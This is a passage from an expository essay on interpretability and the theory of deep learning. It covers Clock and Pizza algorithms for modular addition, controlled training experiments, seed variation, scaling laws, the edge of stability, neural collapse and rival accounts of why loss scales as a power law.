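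½ [cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)]

With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the pairs that add up to 2 are 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6, ignoring order. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. But the midpoints' distances from the centre vary, from 1.00 for 1 + 1 to 0.22 for 3 + 6. A Pizza network should therefore respond more strongly to some pairs than to others with the same answer, depending on how far apart the two inputs are. In a Clock network, the distance between the inputs should not affect the strength of the response.

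Zhong and colleagues found abrupt switches between the two algorithms as they varied the networks' width and attention strength. At one extreme of attention strength, the network gave all tokens equal attention, and at the other, it learned where to attend. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. These results seemed to be clear evidence against universality, since a modest design change had produced a different algorithm for the same simple task.

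Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the idea on a wider family of tasks. In one, the network receives two reorderings of five objects, out of 120 possible, and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, so adding angles is a special case of this method.

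Several known basic sets of matrices would work for this method, and a network can use any combination of them. The main network in the study used two of six, learning one around epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Networks trained with other seeds or settings could use different sets, use a different number of them or learn them in a different order. Chughtai and colleagues see this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, meaning that they have the same features and circuits.

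Even their evidence for the shared principle is disputed. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and proposed a different algorithm, which sorts the reorderings into sets called cosets. The two teams examined nearly identical networks and disagreed about the algorithm, as one would expect from the exhaustive tests on small XOR networks.

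### One algorithm behind the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the competing descriptions are versions of one algorithm. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

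In McCracken and colleagues' account, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the possible answers to a set of numbers that are neighbours when counted around the circle in steps of a certain size. Different frequencies use different step sizes, and only the right answer is in all the sets. This works approximately even for a prime modulus, where the exact theorem would not help. The account also includes coset circuits as a special case, so they conjecture that it extends to reorderings and other group operations.

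McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus would roughly double the number. The counts in trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks followed a logarithmic curve closely over a wide range of moduli. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs are an exception, because the number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned representation makes them use far fewer, but the researchers do not know why.

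In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the Clock does not occur naturally. They looked at all the neurons of one frequency together, both in the networks Zhong and colleagues had published and in hundreds of their own. In both supposed Clocks and supposed Pizzas, more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in two dimensions and had the shape expected of a Pizza. Both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a dependence on distance that Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a Pizza.

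In networks that received the two numbers in separate slots, rather than adding their representations first, the neurons' inputs instead occupied four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family of solutions, because the Pizza's disc is a flattened projection of the torus.

The two papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent confirmations. Other researchers have continued to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, and part of the disagreement is about how much two networks may differ and still use "the same algorithm". The shared account predicts roughly how many frequencies a new network will use, but finding out which ones still requires examining its weights.

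### Changing one thing at a time

In most of these studies, researchers trained networks in different ways and checked whether the results matched. In a controlled training experiment, researchers choose one property of the data, architecture or objective that they suspect causes a mechanism, then change it and hold everything else fixed. They train networks from several seeds with and without the change, ideally giving each pair of runs the same starting weights. They decide in advance how to measure the mechanism. They also check that the altered networks still learn the task, since a mechanism might be missing only because training failed.

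The number of seeds limits what researchers can conclude. Suppose three ordinary runs form a mechanism and three altered runs do not. If the change had no effect and three of the six runs formed the mechanism by chance, all three would be in the ordinary group one time in 20. With five runs in each group, the corresponding chance is one in 252.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of this design. Networks that learn modular addition often leave many neurons nearly unused, and the team asked whether the task requires this or the learning rule causes it. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each to add modulo 31, using the same data and starting weights in the runs they compared.

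They changed the size of the correction that training sends to each neuron's incoming weights in the first hidden layer. For a neuron whose correction has size g, in a layer where the average size is m, the new size is

(1 − β)g + βm

If two neurons receive corrections of size 1 and 3, the average is 2. Setting β to 0.5 changes the sizes to 1.5 and 2.5, and setting it to 1 makes both equal to 2. The direction of each correction stays the same. To measure the result, the team calculated an effective number of neurons from the strengths a₁ to aₙ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

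(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)² / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Four neurons of equal strength count as four, but if two of them have strength zero, the result is two.

Averaged over three seeds, ordinary training produced about 154 effective neurons, and fully equalised corrections produced about 254. Both kinds of network used the same trigonometric algorithm, but accuracy on unseen pairs was slightly lower with equalised corrections, at 97.6% compared with 99.8%. The learning rule therefore produces the concentrated circuit, which the task doesn't require. The number of effective neurons varied much more between learning rules than between seeds.

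Outgoing weights are a questionable measure on their own, because rescaling a neuron can change them without changing what the network computes. Sager and colleagues therefore also measured how much removing each neuron changed the score of the right answer. On this measure, the effective share of neurons rose from 42% to 80% across eight seeds. Both measures show the computation spreading over more neurons, but only outgoing weights show it spreading across nearly the whole layer.

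Spread-out circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, while concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. Ablating neurons in an ordinary network could have correctly measured how concentrated the circuit was, but it would not have shown that a different learning rule would remove that concentration.

### Suppressing a structure in a language model

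Researchers can apply the same design to language models, although each run costs more. Saphra told Quanta that a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words, first formed one type of internal structure and immediately afterwards improved rapidly on difficult points of grammar. This order suggests that the structure helps with grammar, but something else that happened at that time could have caused both.

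*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen, Saphra and colleagues, reports an intervention that can separate these possibilities. The team added a term to the training objective to discourage syntactic attention, in which particular heads attend between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Models that could not form this pattern failed to develop the usual grammatical abilities, which supports the view that those abilities require it under this training recipe. But briefly suppressing the pattern produced a better model than never suppressing it.

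The second result would be hard to discover from a finished model, where ablating the heads could show that the model relies on them but not that forming them had crowded out something else. The result also fits Saphra's idea that parts can compete during training. However, a penalty on attention patterns may have side effects, so the experiment gives stronger evidence about the penalty's effect than about the effect of syntactic attention itself.

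### When seeds split into groups

A change in training can affect some seeds differently from others. In her essay, Saphra describes text classifiers that she and her coauthors trained from different seeds. The models fell into clusters, and a model's cluster predicted how it would generalise to new kinds of text. The researchers identified the clusters by how models were connected on the loss surface. Roughly, two models are connected if the weights of one can change gradually into the weights of the other without performing badly along the way.

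The team looked at earlier checkpoints to check whether the clusters only reflected different speeds of learning, with models in one cluster yet to reach the other. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, which suggests that they had settled there. The seeds therefore produced different lasting outcomes, although some other models did move to the better cluster during training.

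Rosie Zhao and colleagues made a similar point about the size of models in *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many small transformers on artificial tasks that required them to handle longer inputs than they had seen in training. Performance could split into two groups, with some seeds learning the general method and others failing. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that successful runs score 100% and failed runs 10%:

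| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Successful seeds out of ten | 3 | 6 |
| Average score | 37% | 64% |
| Median score | 10% | 100% |

No run scores near the average. Judging by the median, models seem to suddenly gain an ability at the larger size, although the chance of success has only doubled. A researcher with one run at each size could see a jump, no change or a decline. In such cases, a general claim has to be about the probability of each outcome, and a claim about a particular model requires checking which group it belongs to.

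Saphra also uses variation between seeds as a research tool. If an internal structure and a behaviour vary together across many training runs that differ only in seed, they are more likely to be linked than if a researcher had found both in one model. This evidence is still a correlation, but getting it takes less work than designing a way to suppress the structure.

### Following a network through training

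Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure changes during training. Kendiukhov (2025) reviews work in which researchers apply familiar methods, such as classifiers and interventions, to a series of checkpoints to study when circuits form, how models acquire facts and which structures appear only temporarily. Some of this work also draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models with redundant weights, to look for phase transitions, or rapid changes from one kind of solution to another.

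Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished addition network to measure its progress in two ways. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies the network would end up with, and also the loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. These measures divided training into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
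| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It came to rely on the frequencies, while its errors on unseen pairs stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and performance on unseen pairs rose suddenly |

The apparently sudden improvement thus followed thousands of epochs of gradual change. The cause seems to be weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. The trigonometric circuit needs less total weight than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Consistent with this, the network took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and did not generalise at all without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

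This explains the jump well, but Nanda and colleagues could not have used it to predict the jump, because they needed the final network to know which five frequencies to track. They also say they lack a general way to predict when such a transition will happen. Developmental work has come closer to prediction when it identifies a cause that researchers can change. For instance, the explanation of induction heads correctly implied that one-layer models would form them after a suitable architectural change. Predicting when an unfamiliar ability will appear in a new model is much harder.

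### From small networks to large ones

Results from a small network can refute a general claim. If Zhong and colleagues had been right about the Clock and the Pizza, two networks would have been enough to show that the same task does not always lead to the same algorithm. Researchers can also use small networks to test their methods on problems where they already know much of the answer, and can train them with dozens of random seeds where a large model would allow one. Experiments on small networks can't show how often a mechanism occurs in models trained on ordinary text.

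Some findings do reappear elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained on pictures of numbers also grokked modular addition, using periodic features and the same trigonometric identities. This extends the result to a very different kind of model, but the experiment was again small and used the same task.

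Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The model reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays, times of day and ordinary sums. When asked which month comes six months after August, it does not appear to use a separate mechanism that wraps around at 12. Researchers could not have found this sharing in a network trained only on addition modulo 12, because that network would have learned no other kind of addition.

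Quantities can also change with network size even when the general effect remains. In Sager and colleagues' ordinary networks, about 60% of a layer's neurons were effectively in use when the layer had 256 neurons, but only about 16% (332 neurons) when it had 2,048. Equalised corrections still spread the computation over nearly all the neurons in the wider layer.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that training is unusually open to scientific study because researchers can record every weight, activation and update. But they expect the theory they hope for, which would describe realistic deep learning, to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. If so, networks small enough to understand completely may be poor places to look for the laws that govern large ones.

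Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating an experiment at several sizes and on increasingly realistic data, and by predicting each model's result before training it. If the effect of a change stays in the same direction and varies smoothly with size, they have some reason to extrapolate further. They will often have only one training run for the largest models, so they would still need to look for the predicted mechanism in that model's weights and activations.

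## Evidence from laws of loss, curvature and other aggregates

Companies have to extrapolate from smaller training runs to predict how a large, expensive one will turn out. This works best for aggregates, which are quantities computed over many inputs or many weights, such as the average loss. Some aggregates follow simple formulas across many networks, which makes them good candidates for laws. But a formula for the average loss doesn't include features, heads or circuits, so it is unclear how much we can learn from such laws about what a network computes.

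### How researchers find a quantitative law

Researchers first choose an aggregate and one condition that might affect it, such as the number of weights. They vary this condition over a wide range, ideally several powers of ten, and either keep the other settings fixed or retune them for each run. They fit a formula with few constants to the results and use it to predict runs outside the fitted range. Finally, they try to derive the formula from assumptions about the data, the network or the training procedure.

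The prediction step matters because several formulas can fit the same results. In an invented example, let N be the number of weights in millions and L the loss. A power law, L = N^(−0.5), and an exponential curve with a floor, L = 0.247 + 1.08 × e^(−0.364N), both match the first three measurements:

| Weights (millions) | Measured loss | Power law | Exponential with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
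| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 64 | Not yet trained | 0.125 | 0.247 |

Training the fourth model would decide between them. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (*On the origin of neural scaling laws*, 2026) fitted both power laws and exponential curves to results from two-layer transformers trained on web text. The best power laws had a mean squared error about 50 times smaller than the best exponential curves when the amount of data varied, and about 11 times smaller when the number of weights varied. This is good evidence for the power law within the range they tested, but a correct prediction outside that range would be stronger evidence.

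A derivation identifies the assumptions a law depends on, which helps researchers work out where to expect exceptions. The derivation often comes after the law, as Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws of planetary motion did. Simon and colleagues also warn that most aggregates follow no simple law, or none that anyone notices until they plot it against the right quantity. Researchers found the best-known laws by examining many more aggregates than those the laws describe.

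### Scaling laws for loss

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls as a power of its number of weights, the amount of training text and the compute, or total arithmetic, spent on training. Their exponent for weights was 0.076, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that combines weights and data:

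L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and data because text is partly unpredictable. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted this formula to the 2022 results and found E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. With these constants, the formula gives:

| Weights | Training tokens | Loss due to limited weights | Loss due to limited data | Total loss |
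|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.16 | 0.35 | 2.33 |
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 0.36 | 0.15 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 | 2.13 |

According to the formula, a model trained on 20 billion tokens could never reach a loss below 2.17, however many weights it had.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide extra compute between weights and data. The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For a hundred times as much compute, Kaplan's results implied about 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann's implied ten times as much of each. Hoffmann's team tested its conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind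 model with four times as many weights that had used about as much compute.

Later researchers traced much of the disagreement to how the teams counted weights. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, a table that converts each token into activations and makes up a large share of a small model. Barkeshli and colleagues approximately reproduced both results with one set of two-layer transformers. When they counted every weight, the best number of weights and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate. When they left out the embedding weights, the best number of weights grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Their exponent for data was 0.39, further from Kaplan's 0.27.

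The fitted exponent also depends heavily on whether researchers include the irreducible loss. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is a term's exponent multiplied by that term's share of the loss. In the first row of the table, limited weights account for about 14% of the loss, so the slope is only 0.347 × 0.14, or about 0.05. A researcher who fitted a straight line there would report 0.05 as the exponent, and would get a different value at another size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted six Pythia models both ways, leaving out the irreducible loss changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

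The formula is provisional. Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted the effect of data separately for each model size in the 2022 results, which reduced the mean squared error about sixfold. Some improvement was inevitable, since the separate fits have many more constants. But the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so a single β may hide real differences between sizes. The estimates also changed with the range of runs included in the fit, and the reported confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty.

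Each scaling law applies to models of a common design, trained by a given procedure on a given type of text, with settings such as the learning rate tuned at each size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the power law for the number of weights might disappear if someone could find the best possible training procedure for every size. Small models often do badly because training fails to find good weights, even though they exist. In the researchers' experiments, the exponent for the number of weights rose from about 0.35 to 0.5 when they changed how starting weights and learning rates depended on a network's width. They call this result preliminary, and the two sets of runs also differed in the length of the texts and the number processed at each step.

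Power laws for loss have known exceptions, even within a family of models. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, found that six Pythia models lay close to a power law but the seventh and largest did not. Ben Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2022 that carefully selecting training data can make loss fall faster than a power law. A law for average loss also does not directly predict how well a model will do on a particular task.

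### The edge of stability

Gradient descent, the basic training procedure, moves each weight downhill on the loss by an amount proportional to the slope. The constant of proportionality is the step size η, also called the learning rate. Take a loss that depends on one weight x and has a constant curvature λ:

L = ½λx²

The slope is λx, so one step changes x to

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The best value of x is zero, so x is also the error. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature to be below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 20:

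| Curvature | Multiplier at each step | Size of an initial error of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 2.59 |

The minus signs mean that x jumps from one side of the minimum to the other. Above the threshold, each jump is larger than the last.

The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. The calculation seems to imply that training will fail if the sharpness rises above 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that networks routinely reach this threshold without failing. They trained three types of network to classify small photographs, and the sharpness rose until it reached about 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value while the loss continued to fall. They called this regime the edge of stability.

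This couldn't happen if the curvature were constant. Alex Damian and colleagues explained it in 2022 by taking into account how curvature changes as the weights move. A simplified version of their argument has a second weight y that affects the curvature along x:

L = ½λ(y)x²

The slope in the direction of y is ½λ′(y)x², where λ′(y) is the rate at which the curvature increases with y. Gradient descent therefore moves y towards lower curvature, in steps that grow with the square of x. Once the curvature passes the threshold, x swings more widely with each step, so y moves faster. With η = 0.1 and λ′ = 1, a swing of size 1 lowers the curvature by 0.05 in one step, and a swing of size 4 lowers it by 0.8. The curvature falls back below the threshold, and the swings then shrink.

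Researchers understand less about why sharpness rises in the first place. They have proved that it rises in networks without nonlinear functions, but Simon and colleagues say there is still no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

The threshold of 2/η applies to full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. Language models instead train on small batches of text, usually with step sizes that adapt for each weight. Smaller batches tend to reduce the curvature, so a language model's sharpness may not settle at 2/η. Even with full batches, training may end before the sharpness reaches the threshold if the step size is very small.

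### Neural collapse

In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, a regularity in the activations of classifiers (networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes). Late in training, the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for all training images of the same class, such as cats. The average activations for the different classes also spread out as evenly as possible.

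The angles between these averages follow from the symmetry. For C classes, subtract the overall average from each class average and scale the results to length 1. The C vectors then add up to zero. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

C + C(C − 1)c = 0

so c = −1/(C − 1). Three classes are 120° apart and ten classes are about 96° apart. These figures don't depend on what the classes are, so a researcher can predict the angles in a new network before training it.

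Later work showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when training includes a small amount of weight decay. The derivation helps explain why networks with different designs arrive at the same geometry.

The law applies to networks that are trained long enough to separate their training examples almost completely, on classes with similar numbers of examples. When some classes are much rarer than others, the averages of the rare classes tend to end up closer together. The network also needs at least C − 1 dimensions to spread C classes evenly. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens but only 768 activations at each position in its final layer, so it can't spread all its tokens this way. In language model training, the same words can also be followed by different tokens, so the "classes" overlap.

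Neural collapse is a law about a network's internals, unlike the scaling laws. It gives the angle between the average final-layer activations for cats and for dogs. But it doesn't predict which direction in a particular network will represent cats, or how the earlier layers will tell cats from dogs.

### The programme of learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 that includes Cohen and Eric Michaud, see such laws as early pieces of a general theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. They present five lines of evidence that a theory of this type is possible:

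| Line of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Some simplified cases have exact solutions | Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions |
| The mathematics becomes simpler in certain limits | Networks with infinitely wide layers |
| Some aggregates follow simple laws | Scaling laws and the edge of stability |
| Researchers can separate the effects of training settings | Rules for applying a learning rate tuned on a narrow network to a wide one |
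| Different systems behave alike | Image generators with different designs that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures |

The smallest deep linear network shows what an exact solution looks like. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so its overall multiplier is u = w₁w₂. Suppose that the correct multiplier is s and that both weights start from the same small positive value. With very small training steps, u changes at a rate proportional to

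2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so it rises slowly at first, then quickly, before levelling off at s. A larger network that learns several independent relationships this way learns the strong ones before the weak ones. The apparently sudden improvements therefore come from a smooth process.

Infinitely wide networks are more directly relevant to interpretability. These networks can learn in two ways, depending on how strongly researchers scale down the output at the start of training. In the "lazy" regime, the weights and hidden activations barely change, but many tiny changes together alter the output. In the "rich" regime, the hidden activations adapt to the data and groups of neurons specialise. A theory of lazy networks can be exact, but it leaves out how features form, which is a large part of what interpretability researchers want to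 explain.

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, derive its assumptions from a basic description of training, and specify where it stops working. They apply the first requirement to one of their own guiding ideas, which is that finite networks imperfectly approximate infinite ones, saving resources but performing worse. The idea would be false if someone found a general benefit of finite size that could not be obtained in any other way.

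Simon and colleagues consider the decisive test for any explanation of scaling laws to be whether it can predict the exponents in realistic settings from facts about the data and the network. They acknowledge that no existing theory can do this reliably, so the theory of scaling is unfinished by this standard.

### Deriving a scaling law from parts

One proposed explanation connects the smooth fall in average loss to the separate parts that interpretability researchers study. Michaud and colleagues suppose that predicting text requires many distinct pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a given part or not, and it learns the most frequently needed parts first. In the simplest version, predicting each token requires only one part, and a randomly chosen token requires part k with probability

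p_k ∝ k^−(1+a)

Suppose the loss is H on tokens whose part is missing and M on all others. After the network has learned the first n parts, its average loss is

L_n = M + (H − M)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

For large n, the sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(1+a) from n to infinity, apart from a constant factor. That area is n^(−a)/a, so

L_n − M ∝ n^(−a)

If a = 0.5, learning four times as many parts halves the loss above M, because 4^(−0.5) = ½.

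Michaud and colleagues turn this into a law about size by assuming that every part takes up the same number of weights. The number of parts is then proportional to N, and the exponent for weights is a. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each part. Rarer parts then require more text, and the exponent for data becomes a/(1 + a). With a = 0.5, the exponent for data is ⅓, and halving the loss above M takes four times as many weights or eight times as much data.

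They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input contained a marker for the subtask and 100 binary digits, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three of those digits was odd or even. Each subtask used its own three digits, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly starting with the most frequent. Networks went from failure to success on individual subtasks quite abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that many sudden changes can produce a smooth scaling law, but it doesn't show that language models scale for this reason.

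The results for language models are less clear. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but more often it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on several parts at once. They also automatically grouped predictions into apparent skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly matched the exponent of 0.083 they had measured for the models' loss. However, they left out the irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues' analysis of the same models shows how much this lowers the exponent.

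Michaud acknowledged in April 2026 that the hypothesis is not falsifiable without an agreed way to decompose a network into parts. A supporter can explain a sudden fall in a token's loss by saying that the network learned one part, and a gradual fall by saying that it learned several. Researchers would need a way to identify and count the parts without relying on these loss curves.

Under the model, the exponent for data should be smaller than the exponent for weights, which can be tested without identifying any parts. Refitting α to the 2022 results gives 0.347, so the exponent for data should be 0.347/1.347, or about 0.26, but the fitted exponent is 0.367. This counts against the simplest version of the model but doesn't refute the central idea, since parts may differ in how many weights or examples they require.

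*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model by deriving the power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions. In this version, networks learn many parts gradually and in parallel rather than one after another. This better fits the gradual improvement seen on most tokens, but it makes the parts harder to count.

### Two rival accounts

Barkeshli and colleagues question whether scaling laws require a power law in the data. They generated sequences by moving repeatedly from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour on a random graph with 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next point. The points had broadly similar frequencies, and the statistical connection between earlier and later points faded exponentially with distance. The data therefore contained no power laws, but the loss still fell as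 a power of both the number of weights and the amount of data.

This is a problem for the quantization model as a general explanation of scaling. If learning the links from each point counts as one part, the parts are about equally common, and the loss should fall linearly with the number of parts learned. Scaling therefore doesn't require a power law in the data, although one might still determine the exponents for natural language. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws could develop in a network's activations even when the data contain none.

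They then trained similar transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a program that chose each token using only the one before it, and two intermediate datasets came from small transformers:

| Source of the training sequences | Average exponent for weights | Average exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Statistics of neighbouring tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
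| One-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The exponents clearly depend on the data, and the exponent for weights falls most when the text begins to depend on more than the preceding token. The exponents differ little between natural text and text from a two-layer transformer, perhaps because the models tested also had only two layers.

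Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and calculate an exponent from measurements of text. Their theory applies when the amount of data, rather than the size of the model or the compute, limits performance. It starts from two regularities:

- The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, as n^(−r).
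- The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as a reader takes more preceding tokens into account, with the remainder shrinking as n^(−g).

A model trained on D tokens can't detect arbitrarily weak correlations, because random variation in the sample produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. It can therefore use earlier tokens only up to the distance n* at which the real correlation is about as strong as this noise:

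(n*)^(−r) ≈ D^(−½), which gives n* ∝ D^(1/(2r))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining excess loss comes mainly from the tokens beyond it:

excess loss ∝ (n*)^(−g) = D^(−g/(2r))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured r = 0.88 and g = 0.325. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. Ten times as much data should therefore increase the usable distance about 3.7 times and reduce the excess loss to about 65% of its previous value. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141.

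The researchers compared these predictions with transformers trained from scratch on datasets of different sizes. The fitted exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error for all eight dataset sizes on Wikipedia, and for up to the first 10 of 12 on TinyStories. The theory also correctly predicted that the learning curves for different amounts of preceding text would nearly coincide after rescaling. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, since they did not adjust any constants to match the curves.

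The prediction still depends partly on trained models. There are too many possible sequences to calculate g by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of models trained on the most data. Several types of model gave consistent values, which suggests that g is a property of the text. For Wikipedia, they estimated r only from distances of up to about 32 tokens, the range their models could use, because correlations followed a different pattern at longer distances.

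The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because scaling might come both from using more of the past and from learning individual transitions more accurately, in proportions that depend on the data. In a random walk, the next point depends only on the current one, so the loss can fall only if the model learns the transitions more accurately. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the error from imperfectly learned transitions is small for language. The two accounts' exponents for data can't be compared directly, because Barkeshli and colleagues separate out the irreducible loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the whole loss.

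Of these results, Cagnetta and colleagues' comes closest to meeting the standard of learning mechanics, but it covers only one exponent at a small scale. With their largest datasets, models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. They don't know whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. They also expect it to fail for shallow networks, which can't learn quickly enough from the preceding tokens available to them.

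### Whether aggregate laws explain what a network computes

Two networks with the same average loss can differ in their circuits, the facts they have learned and the requests they refuse. Critics can therefore object that aggregate laws reveal nothing about what a network computes. Barkeshli and colleagues' results partly support this objection. They trained two-layer transformers that could use only 100 tokens of context. The exponent relating loss to the number of weights averaged 0.354, almost the same as the 0.347 refitted to DeepMind's far larger models, so whatever else the larger models had learned hardly affected it.

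Averaging also gives some predictions much more influence than others. Michaud and colleagues found that the Pythia models predicted many tokens almost perfectly, and that most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. A scaling law for the average therefore mainly describes how models improve on tokens they still predict badly, while many known circuits explain predictions that models get right.

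Simon and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say learning mechanics will be too low-level by itself to answer questions about meaning, and they expect researchers to combine it with mechanistic interpretability, much as scientists combine physics with biology. They think learning mechanics could clarify when common assumptions hold, such as that features correspond to directions or that a circuit occupies only a few parts of a network. It could also explain why particular mechanisms form during training.

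The objection is also too broad if it covers every law in the programme. Neural collapse describes the arrangement of a network's activations, and some laws even apply to individual weights. Take the ReLU unit discussed earlier, with one incoming weight w, one outgoing weight v and no bias. If training takes extremely small steps and uses no weight decay, then

w² − v² stays constant

This holds because such a unit can be rescaled without changing its output. The version with weights 2 and 3 keeps a difference of −5 between the squared weights throughout training, while the equivalent version with weights 4 and 1.5 keeps 13.75. Ordinary training steps are larger, so the difference slowly drifts. This is a general law about specific weights, but we can't tell from it whether the unit detects commas or medical terms.

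Another regularity is more closely related to the network's function. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first layer's weights tend to be strongest along the input directions to which the trained network's output is most sensitive. Simon and colleagues describe the rule as inexact but often strikingly accurate. However, researchers have to train the network before they can measure either the weights or the sensitivity.

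Deriving a mechanism from the data and training procedure, then finding it in a network nobody had examined, would answer the objection more fully. Theorists have begun to study induction heads and the waves that networks use for modular addition this way. Most of this work uses simplified models, and Simon and colleagues expect that it will take considerable time to extend the theory to large language models.

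## Evidence from behaviour alone

Researchers can study which questions a model gets wrong by giving it carefully chosen inputs and recording its answers. They can't work this out from a scaling law for loss. They don't need access to weights or activations, so they can test commercial models whose weights are private and compare models with entirely different designs.

### The case for starting with behaviour

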